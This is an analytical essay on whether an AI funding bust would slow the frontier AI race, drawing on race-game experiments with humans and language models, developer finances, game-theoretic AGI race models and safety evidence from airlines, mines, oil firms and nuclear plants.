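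The player in front at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, but could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum set for each version of the race. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen the unsafe option in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Players who finished behind faced no such risk.

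The results supported neither of the main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered before collecting data. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice among gambles, did not predict unsafe moves.

In exploratory analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. In the fullest version of that analysis, when a player had just played safe and was roughly level with the rival, the odds that the player's next move was unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. This is closer to matching a rival's risks than to waiting for the rival to fail. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. A separate analysis allowed for some pairs choosing unsafe more often than others throughout the race, and there the effect was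 smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence that players make more unsafe moves when they fall behind is weaker. In the analysis that accounted for a player's first move, each step ahead was associated with roughly a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move, a barely significant effect (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the effect was not significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival had chosen safe, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again.

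The rules give trailing players a good reason to take risks, whether or not they fear falling behind. A player certain to lose gains 1.4 units from every unsafe move and risks nothing. A player certain to win gains the same amount, but in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, each unsafe move adds almost 7 percentage points to their chance of losing more than 100 units. A trailing player is a little like the owner of an indebted company, who keeps the gains from a gamble but avoids much of the loss.

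But the experiment is evidence about rivalry, not survival pressure, because players had no debts, could not run out of money and stayed in the race however far behind they fell. In the AI industry, a company's technical position may not match its finances. The company with the best model could also have the largest debts, and a company a year behind it could have a profitable business to live on. To test survival pressure, researchers would need to give players limited cash and remove them from the race when it ran out.

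### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), again including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared their choices with those of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

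The models also seemed to respond to different information. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each group's moves and measured how much each piece of information contributed. For people, the rival's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight and the gap between the players supplied 14 percent. The rival's move was also the main predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, at 51 percent. For GPT-5-nano, the gap supplied 44 percent and the rival's move only 4 percent.

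It is unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required it to update the state of the race after a move. The researchers also found that unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when they told models to act as executives with a high appetite for risk instead of a low one.

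Two of the models also played in races with more than two companies, in which every company used the same model.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, unsafe moves | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe moves | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. In these races, when GPT-5-nano had no instructions about its appetite for risk, it chose unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent of the time when last. When told to seek risk, it chose unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Pham and colleagues think this may be because unsafe moves put companies in the lead, so more of the leaders were already taking risks.

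The results cannot isolate the effect of having more rivals because adding companies also reduced what each one earned. The companies share an income of 4 in every round, and a safe move costs 1. If everyone plays safe, each company makes a profit of 1 in a two-company race, breaks even with four companies and loses 0.2 a round with five. A bust could instead leave fewer rivals and lower earnings, a combination that neither experiment tested.

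## Why the race might continue much as before

A bust could ruin hundreds of AI companies and still leave every frontier developer in business. Some earn enough from advertising to pay for their next model without investors. Others need investors but raised a great deal of money while it was easy to get. Their leaders may also be pursuing goals that share prices do not measure. The same companies would then keep racing for largely the same reasons, much as Leicht predicts.

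### How the developers pay for their work

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they can pay for training models with profits from businesses much older than chatbots. Their spending still has limits, because most of the biggest spenders on data centres now spend more than they bring in and have to borrow, use their savings or build less. But a company can build fewer data centres and still stay in the race.

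xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes. Its future therefore depends on how long SpaceX is willing and able to pay for it. In China, Alibaba can pay for its models out of online shopping and cloud computing, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Chatham House adds that Chinese developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private capital.

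Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI, so a bust would test them hardest. The figures below for Anthropic come mostly from its share-sale prospectus, as analysed in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The figures for OpenAI come from leaks to the press.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | About $10 billion |
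| Cash flow | $3.45 billion generated in the first half of 2026 | $45 billion used in 2026 (forecast) |
| Money on hand | $122 billion, plus about $79 billion from its listing | $130 billion |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion at its listing | $1.25 trillion in its current funding round |
| Latest fundraising | $81 billion share sale, larger than planned | About $11 billion of the $20 billion sought |

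Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the expected range had been $70 to $78 and that the company had enlarged the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million. Existing shareholders sold a small part of these, which left about $79 billion for Anthropic before fees. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, well below the $1.8 to $2 trillion that Tully had said was expected three weeks earlier. By 4 December the shares had risen 45 percent, which implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion.

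Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The loss is weak evidence of whether the company could survive a bust. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for its shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost, which produced a loss on paper. Tully calculates that without this and a few other non-cash items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

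Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are a bigger concern. Tully counts seven contracts for computing power, together worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, even if it has no use for the capacity. Parekh and Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

### OpenAI in early December 2026

OpenAI is a private company, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from a few newspaper reports. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its own outlook. The revenue figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which cited anonymous sources. Annualised revenue is revenue from a short period, such as a month,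 scaled up to a full year. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the number.

OpenAI's revenue stalled abruptly after growing about 50 percent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to an earlier Journal report repeated in The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model only on 17 November, so it cannot explain all of the two flat months.

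The Financial Times is the main source on OpenAI's funding round. In September, the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 25 October it had lowered the valuation it sought to $1.25 trillion, with the investment firm Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Within a week it had also cut the amount to about $20 billion because some investors had reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). On 2 November the Journal reported that OpenAI had raised less than half of its original target (relayed in Tangermann, 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*).

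A month later the round was still open. OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients had shown any interest.

The forecast that OpenAI will use $45 billion of cash this year comes from a third publication, The Information. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, says this is 80 percent more than OpenAI expected at the start of the year, and that the company expects to use another $40 billion in 2027. Fortune obtained the $130 billion figure for OpenAI's balance sheet from its own unnamed source. Dozens of articles repeat these numbers, but the numbers come from a handful of leaks, so the repetition adds little confidence.

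### How long the money would last

Even if OpenAI raised no more money, $130 billion would cover more than three years of cash burn at the rate it forecasts for 2027. That forecast presumably assumes that revenue starts growing again. If revenue were $25 billion a year below plan and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $65 billion a year and the money would last two years. Todd thought investors might stay away for about that long, so OpenAI could survive a whole bust.

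Anthropic has more cash and was generating more in the first half of the year, but its contracts could become hard to meet. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing power, so half the revenue would barely have covered that one cost. Its contracts commit it to much more spending, including $441 billion that it cannot cancel. Its cash and the proceeds of its listing come to about $200 billion, so it would have to find some $240 billion elsewhere. That is about three and a half years of its entire revenue at the third quarter's rate.

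If a bust halved the value of the capacity Anthropic has promised to buy, the company would in effect have a debt of about $220 billion, slightly more than all its cash. The payments are due over several years, though, and suppliers might renegotiate. SpaceX might be less willing than the others, because it owns xAI, a competing developer, and could move Anthropic's capacity there.

A deep bust is therefore most dangerous for OpenAI if it begins soon, and for Anthropic if it begins after customers have stopped increasing their AI purchases but before the contracts run out. xAI could disappear without going bankrupt if SpaceX decided that rockets and satellites were a better use of its money. Google and Meta are the least likely to fail, although either could decide to spend much less on AI.

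A developer that survives a bust may still change how it operates. A company with enough money for three years starts saving as soon as it doubts that more will come, and what it cuts first affects how safely it develops AI. The case for little change is strongest for a bust that ends within two or three years, before any leading developer has to make very deep cuts.

### Who would be left, and how close they would be

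In a worse bust, OpenAI could fail. That would affect the race most if it left one company far ahead, because a wide lead allows the leader to be careful. The events of 2026 suggest that no company would have such a lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. In the fourth quarter, OpenAI struggled. Huxiu puts its share of API spending (what software makers pay to build AI models into their own products) at 5.9 percent, compared with 23.9 percent at the same stage of the GPT-6 launch. Meanwhile, Google's new Neon model was winning customers, according to Forlini.

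Popularity with customers is only a rough guide to technical capability, but a lead that changes hands within a few months is narrow. If OpenAI dropped out, Anthropic and Google would remain close together, and Meta and xAI could still pay for large models. There would be one fewer developer, but the gap at the top would hardly change. That outcome fits the third position well, even though the bust would have ruined one of the world's most famous companies.

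A wide gap would open only if a much more destructive bust removed or crippled both OpenAI and Anthropic and led Meta and SpaceX to spend their money on something else. Google might then have a long lead over every other American developer, but how much Google could slow down would depend on how it saw its Chinese competitors.

A merger could change the race more than a company's failure would. With OpenAI's models and researchers, Google might move ahead of Anthropic, or Meta or SpaceX might catch up with the leaders.

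### What a buyer would keep

No frontier developer has bought another after a bust, so there is no close precedent for what would happen to the safety staff. A buyer would have commercial reasons to keep some of them, because customers want models that follow instructions and do not leak their data, and people who know a model's faults are useful to whoever sells it next. The buyer would have less commercial reason to keep researchers who study dangers that might appear in more powerful systems, since their work would not bring in revenue soon and the buyer may already have a similar team. Researchers who disliked their new employer's plans would also have fewer places to go in a bust.

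Whether the safety commitments survived would depend partly on the form of the sale. A buyer of a whole company usually takes over its contracts and legal duties, but a buyer of only the models and chips from a bankrupt company can usually leave most of its obligations behind. A published safety policy is usually a public promise that the company can revise, so a buyer could replace it with its own. Legal requirements that apply to the activity, such as California's for anyone who trains a large enough model, are harder to escape.

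According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Those directors could refuse to sell to a buyer they thought careless, at least while the company was solvent. In a bankruptcy, creditors and a court would have much more influence, and they would care mainly about the price. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

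Commitments can also lapse without a sale or a shortage of money. Tan cites OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team in May 2024, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. The team's two leaders had just resigned, and AI investment was booming. So it would be optimistic to expect a buyer in a bust to keep more commitments than the law or its customers required.

### Whether a Western bust would put China ahead

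Even if every American developer slowed down, they might still feel pressure to compete if Chinese developers kept going. In December 2025, Chatham House argued that China was uniquely placed to endure a bust and perhaps gain from one. It expected American companies short of money to raise prices, lay off skilled staff and look for military contracts. Chinese companies, which offer smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download, could then take the customers the Americans left behind, especially in developing countries. Once a government or business has built its systems around Chinese AI, switching becomes expensive, so the advantage could last.

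Chatham House's argument is mainly about who would sell the most AI. A country can supply most of the world with cheap models and still be behind in building the most capable ones. Spending on the incremental improvements and practical applications that Chatham House praises might even draw effort away from the frontier. Chatham House also assumed that language models had reached a plateau and had no clear route to profit. Models kept improving through 2026, and Anthropic now makes a profit before non-cash charges. A bust could still happen for other reasons, but it need not take the form Chatham House imagined.

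State funding would only partly protect Chinese developers. Many also rely on private investors, who would probably become more cautious after a US crash, and Chatham House accepts that the effects would spread around the world. State support can also come with instructions, and a government that wants AI in factories and public services may fund that rather than a race to AGI.

Computing power is the harder constraint. Chatham House's discussion of chips suggests that Chinese developers would benefit greatly from American ones. The United States had just agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and Chatham House thought Washington might respond to a bust by tightening export controls again. Smuggling would weaken such controls, and they could encourage China to develop its own chips. But a bust would also leave Nvidia with unsold chips and a strong reason to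 ask for permission to export them. A bust could therefore give Chinese developers more chips or fewer, depending on what Washington decides.

A short bust would narrow the gap between American and Chinese developers without closing it. The time needed to catch up depends on how far behind China starts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American developers have eight times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and a bust stops all American growth. If Chinese computing power doubles every year, China catches up in three years. If the bust also slows China to doubling every two years, it takes six. Starting from a factor of four shortens these times to two and four years. Better algorithms could shorten them further by partly making up for a shortage of chips.

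That could be enough to keep the race going. American developers could feel threatened while still in the lead, and if their government saw the gap narrowing, it might pay for what investors no longer would. Chatham House notes that the Pentagon had already awarded AI contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Replacing investors altogether would cost far more. Just covering the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027 would cost the government $40 billion.

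### A prize that investors do not price

Investors value a developer by the profits they expect from it. Before Anthropic's listing, the investment manager Will Hobbs told Krudy that the valuation was too high because of unknowns such as the size of the market and the company's "moats", lasting advantages that keep competitors from taking its customers. Someone can have these doubts and still believe that AI will soon transform the world.

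Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, rather than mainly selling more of its present products. On his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without this. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the whole industry does, although it did postpone training a model a few weeks later. A bust would not change a plan like this unless it also changed the company's view of what AI can do. OpenAI faces a similar problem in a weaker position. Huxiu comments that competition makes it hard for OpenAI to slow its expansion even as the conditions that supported that expansion get worse.

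Tan's suicide region, where two states each deploy AGI at an expected loss, shows how extreme this can become. The value of AGI is V, the cost of deploying it is I, the chance that it is safe is a, the cost of a catastrophe to each state is D, and the second state's share of the value is S. The expected payoffs are

going first: (1 − S)aV − (1 − a)D − I

going second: SaV − (1 − a)D.

Both lines contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − a)D, so the loss cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. The difference is (1 − 2S)aV − I. A state therefore wants to go first whenever the value of AGI is high enough to cover the cost of deployment, however bad the catastrophe would be.

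In the earlier example, AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, deploying it costs 10, a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100, and the state that comes second gains nothing from AGI. If AGI is worth 60 to the state that deploys first, going first has an expected payoff of −30 and going second has one of −50. Both states would get zero if neither deployed, but each expects the other to deploy, so each chooses to go first despite the expected loss.

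A worse catastrophe does not discourage anyone. A state with no rival would deploy only if V were above

[I + (1 − a)D] / [(1 − S)a],

which is 120 in the example. If the catastrophe cost 200 instead of 100, this threshold would rise to 220, but the value at which two rivals start to rush would stay at 20. The range of values in which they deploy at an expected loss would become twice as wide. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race by frightening people, unless it led governments to change what the competitors stood to gain or lose.

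Developers that consider themselves safer than their rivals have an even stronger reason to hurry. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds it in public arguments by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. If a developer thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 40 percent, going first reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by 10, which equals the cost of deployment in the example. The developer would therefore want to go first however far AGI's commercial value fell, as long as it stayed above zero.

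A bust could still help in this model by allowing more time for safety research. Tan assumes that the chance of safety rises with the time spent on it, quickly at first and then more slowly. Reaching 80 percent would take about 2.3 times as long as reaching 50 percent. The range of values at which both states deploy at a loss would then shrink from 20–120 to 12.5–37.5. They would still rush, and would start at a lower value than before, but with much better odds of safety. This benefit would disappear if the bust also stopped the research.

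The result holds only while each side is sure that the other will deploy. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which two competitors choose whether to race before the race begins. There, both can hold back if the danger is greater than the advantage of being first. In Tan's own model, the danger would again affect the leader's choice if reliable monitoring showed that its rival could not deploy for a long time, because the leader could then compare deploying with waiting. A bust that visibly crippled every rival could have the same effect. But with several developers able to pay for years of further work, a leader would have little reason to think its rivals were so far from deploying.

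### Whether shareholders could force a slowdown

The main objection to this view is that training frontier models costs so much that even rich companies have to answer to their shareholders. An executive may believe that the winner of the race will control a technology worth more than the rest of the economy, but shareholders who don't believe it can ask why the company is spending their profits on it.

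There is some evidence of this pressure. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that in late October 2026, investors questioned whether the largest technology companies would earn enough from their data centres and chips, and several of those companies announced capital spending or forecasts below analysts' expectations. This evidence is weak because spending can fall short of analysts' estimates and still be higher than the year before. Construction or delivery delays could also explain some of the difference.

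Investors have more power over a company that is asking them for money. They made OpenAI accept a smaller round and a lower valuation than it wanted, and they bought Anthropic's shares for well below the price first expected. A company that funds itself from its earnings can ignore investors for longer, because nobody can withdraw money it has already earned. A fall in its share price may still make it more expensive to pay employees in shares and lead some researchers to leave.

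Voting rights also limit what shareholders can do. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the trust chooses most of the directors. People who bought shares in November can sell them if they dislike the company's spending, but they cannot replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google also hold shares with extra votes. These founders are therefore among the people best able to ignore a sceptical stock market, and their companies are among the most likely to survive one.

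Anthropic's founders can outvote their shareholders, but the company may still need to sell more shares to pay the suppliers it has contracts with, and investors can refuse to buy them. Google is in a stronger position because it has profits from other businesses as well as founders with voting power. Shareholder pressure would probably slow Anthropic and OpenAI more than Google, and Google would then gain ground without spending more.

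If investors instead made every developer cut its spending by the same proportion, all of them would slow down and none would gain on the others. The race would last longer, but each developer would have the same reason to fear that a rival would get ahead by cutting corners on safety.

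## Whether firms short of money cut safety

No frontier developer has yet been through a long shortage of money, but many airlines, factories, mines and banks have, and their records can help to test two predictions. The first is that a company short of money puts off maintenance, training or testing, which makes accidents more likely. The second is that it bets on a risky project because only a big win would rescue it, which is the risk-shifting that Jensen and Meckling described. A company can do either without the other. An airline that services its engines less often isn't betting on a big win, and an oil company can drill in unexplored ground without endangering anyone. There is much better evidence for the first prediction than for the second.

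### Routine safety spending

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the next year. At a company with 10,000 employees and an average injury rate, that would mean about 436 injuries a year instead of 413. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 percent.

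Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so the link between debt and injuries does not simply reflect heavy borrowing in dangerous industries. The debt also came before the injuries. But a firm whose management is getting worse might both borrow more and have more injuries. And the link between injuries and the firm's cash disappeared when they made this comparison.

They therefore looked for events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

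| Event | Firms affected | Estimated effect on injuries of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax cut on foreign profits brought home, 2004 | Firms with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer | Less certain when matching workplaces within the same industry |
| Credit squeeze, 2007–08 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due lost cash | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the squeeze |
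| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies' other businesses gained cash when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 firms |

Cohn and Wardlaw scaled these percentages up to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which is about 15 percent of a firm's assets. The tax cut and the credit squeeze were each less than a third of that size, and injuries changed by only 2 to 3 percent in those two cases.

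The credit squeeze is the event most like an investment bust, but it is also the least reliable test of the three. To address this, Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces on one characteristic at a time, including their earlier injury trend. The estimated effect on safety was harmful in every comparison and statistically significant in all but one. A hidden difference between firms is also unlikely to explain the same pattern in all three events, because they affected largely different firms.

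Safety spending is easy to cut because the saving is immediate, while the benefits of safety are slow to appear and hard to prove. Safety staff told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were an important obstacle to their work. Cuts can also hurt the company, since Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury costs a firm about $99,000 through things like lost work and higher wages for dangerous jobs. A firm short of cash may skip even precautions that would save it more money than they cost.

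There is some contrary evidence. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. That study had a small sample and did not follow the same workplaces over time. It also counted only what inspectors recorded, and a firm can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule.

Airline accidents are closer to the harm people fear from AI, since they can kill customers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

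This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline with itself in other years. That makes it harder to explain the link by arguing that good managers produce both profits and safety.

The effect seems to depend on the airline's size. When each airline is compared with itself, the same rise in margin goes with about 21 percent fewer accidents at small airlines, 14 percent fewer at medium-sized ones and 5 percent fewer at large ones. The figure for large airlines is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, may watch them more closely. The differences between the groups are uncertain, though, because there were only 1.3 accidents per airline per year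 on average.

Less serious incidents are easier to study because they are more common. Between 1981 and 1986, small and medium-sized airlines reported fewer of them when profits were higher, but large airlines reported more. Careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, so the result for large airlines may not mean that they had more of them.

A later study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a summary from Brigham Young University. An airline's chance of an accident was 7 percent lower for every 10 percent by which it missed or beat its profit goal. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal and a small saving could decide whether it got there.

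If Madsen is right, a developer that expects to just reach a revenue target before a funding round might cut more corners than one that has already missed it badly. Rose could not have found this pattern, because the study's main model assumes that each extra point of margin has the same proportional effect. The two results can still both be true, because Madsen looked at how airlines performed against their own goals, and an airline can do much worse than last year without being near bankruptcy.

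Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines in financial distress also let other kinds of quality slip, as measured by mishandled baggage and late flights. Bankruptcy affected quality differently, perhaps because an American airline in bankruptcy can keep flying while a court holds off its creditors, which relieves some of the shortage of cash. A developer might likewise be most careless in the months before it files for bankruptcy. However, lost bags are a poor measure of safety, because passengers notice them at once but may not notice a skipped inspection for years.

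Financial strain is linked to product recalls as well as to injuries and accidents. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher chance of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Some of their tests used sudden industry-wide falls in cash flow, which individual firms did not cause. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* attributes their findings to firms investing too little, which would make them evidence of routine cuts rather than gambling. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because someone has to find the fault and act on it. A firm short of money has a reason to put off an expensive recall, so the effect on product safety could be larger than the effect on recalls.

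Lenders can add to the pressure. Many loans include covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt, and a borrower that breaks one gives its lenders more say over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety gets worse after firms break covenants, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that creditors demand. Breaking a covenant is also a sign that a company was already in trouble, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline in safety the creditors caused.

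### Less demand as well as less money

A bust could reduce both developers' funding and demand for AI, and evidence from mining suggests that the two have opposite effects on safety. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines as world metal prices rose and fell. When prices rise, a mine has more money for safety, but it also loses more revenue for each hour it stops production to repair a machine.

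Injuries and safety violations at mines rose substantially when metal prices rose, but injuries fell when a mine gained cash for other reasons. A shortage of money therefore seems to make mines more dangerous, but the harm from a boom in demand generally outweighs the benefit of the extra cash.

The finding that mines become less safe when prices rise is probably the best field evidence that a bust would ease the AI race. If falling prices have the opposite effect, mines should become safer in a slump even though they have less money. Similarly, a developer that expected to earn less from its next model would lose less by stopping to test it.

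Whether the comparison with mines holds depends on the cause of the bust. If customers stopped wanting AI, developers would be like mines after a fall in metal prices. If lenders pulled back while the potential rewards of AI stayed high, developers would be more like mines that lost cash while metal prices stayed high, a situation in which mine injuries should rise. The price changes that Charles and colleagues used were also short-lived. Mines have a special reason to hurry while prices are briefly high, so a lasting slump might improve safety less than their results suggest.

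### Larger gambles

The oil and gas industry is a good place to test whether struggling companies gamble. A company can drill development wells in a field it knows, or exploratory wells where it may find nothing. Listed US companies must report their spending on each. A well takes only months to drill, so a discovery could save a company before its lenders give up on it.

Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, collected these reports for 184 companies and found that they took less risk when they had more debt. Exploration was riskier than development, with 26.4 percent of exploratory wells failing, compared with 4.3 percent of development wells. The average company put 32 percent of its investment into exploration and related land. This share was 8.5 percent lower, or about 29 percent of investment, when debt was one standard deviation higher. It was 21.6 percent lower, or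 about 25 percent of investment, when a company's debt was in the top quarter of the sample. Companies also reduced exploration in the years before they went bankrupt.

Gilje used the falls in energy prices of 1998 and 2008 to rule out the possibility that some companies borrowed more because they were already planning safer investments. The falls hit some companies harder than others because the companies owned different mixes of oil and gas. The estimated chance of default rose from 3 to 44 percent in the harder-hit group and from 4 to 18 percent in a comparison group with similar debt. The harder-hit group cut its risky drilling by more.

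Lenders seem to explain much of this. The cuts were greatest at companies that had borrowed from banks, had to repay soon, or had agreed to more and stricter financial covenants. None of the banks explicitly limited exploration, but companies may have held back because they expected to need those banks again, or because a failed well could put them in breach of a covenant.

However, a company short of cash may drill fewer exploratory wells because it prefers wells that pay quickly, rather than out of caution. An AI developer that dropped speculative research to concentrate on products would look just as prudent by this measure, whether or not it cut safety testing.

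Oil and gas companies avoid gambles under financial pressure, but there is also a sign that indebted ones hurry. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) examined projects at 69 oil and gas companies and found that heavily indebted ones completed projects early, even though this reduced the projects' long-run earnings. They did this most just before renegotiating their debts, apparently to offer lenders more valuable collateral. An AI developer about to raise money could have a similar reason to release a model early, since a finished model may impress investors more than one still being tested.

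Other evidence on whether distressed companies gamble is mixed. In studies cited by Gilje, Andrade and Kaplan found no unusually risky investments among 31 distressed companies, but Eisdorfer found that distressed companies invested more when conditions were more volatile, as risk-shifting theory predicts.

Banks provide more support for the theory. The US deposit insurance system worked well for about fifty years, then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) attributes the trouble to increased competition, which reduced banks' franchise value and so led them to take on riskier assets and hold less capital against losses. Keeley tested this explanation using data on 85 large US banking groups from 1970 to 1986.

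This explanation fits the model of Hellmann and colleagues. But much else changed in American banking over those years, and later tests of whether less valuable banks take more risk have had mixed results. The banks also had a special incentive to take risks, because their deposit insurance cost the same however much risk they took and insured depositors had little reason to care. Keeley's work therefore only modestly supports the idea that developers would be more careful if a bust left them with fewer rivals.

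### Nuclear plants after their sale

The safety record of American nuclear power shows that the prospect of valuable future income can give firms a reason to protect the public. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Many people expected the new owners to neglect safety to save money.

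Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and less radiation exposure among employees. They also produced considerably more electricity.

Hausman thinks this happened because the new owners lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Running a finished reactor was cheap compared with burning fossil fuels, so each day of operation was very profitable, and a safety problem could mean a long shutdown. Regulated utilities had less reason to worry about shutdowns because they could often pass their costs on to customers.

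The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and reanalyzed unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. If Lei and Tsai are right, the case for an improvement is weak, but their result does not mean that the sales made the reactors more dangerous.

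The new owners were under pressure to make money but were not short of it. Hausman warns that the result might not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner could decide that some repairs were no longer worth making. A failing AI developer is more like that plant than like the profitable ones. Hausman also says that the mechanism depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant.

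### What carries over to AI

A developer short of money would probably cut some of its safety work, as these other companies did, because long-term safety research is at least as easy to put off as maintenance or staff training.

If conditional disaster risk rose by the same proportion as injuries do after a one-standard-deviation loss of cash flow, a risk of 10 percent would become about 11 percent. A delay that gave people time to learn more about safety could easily offset that increase. But a bust could take away most of a developer's outside funding, a far bigger shock than any in these studies, and there is no good reason to assume that the harm would grow in proportion to the shock. Closing the team that knows how to run tests might do a great deal of damage, even if postponing a few tests would do little.

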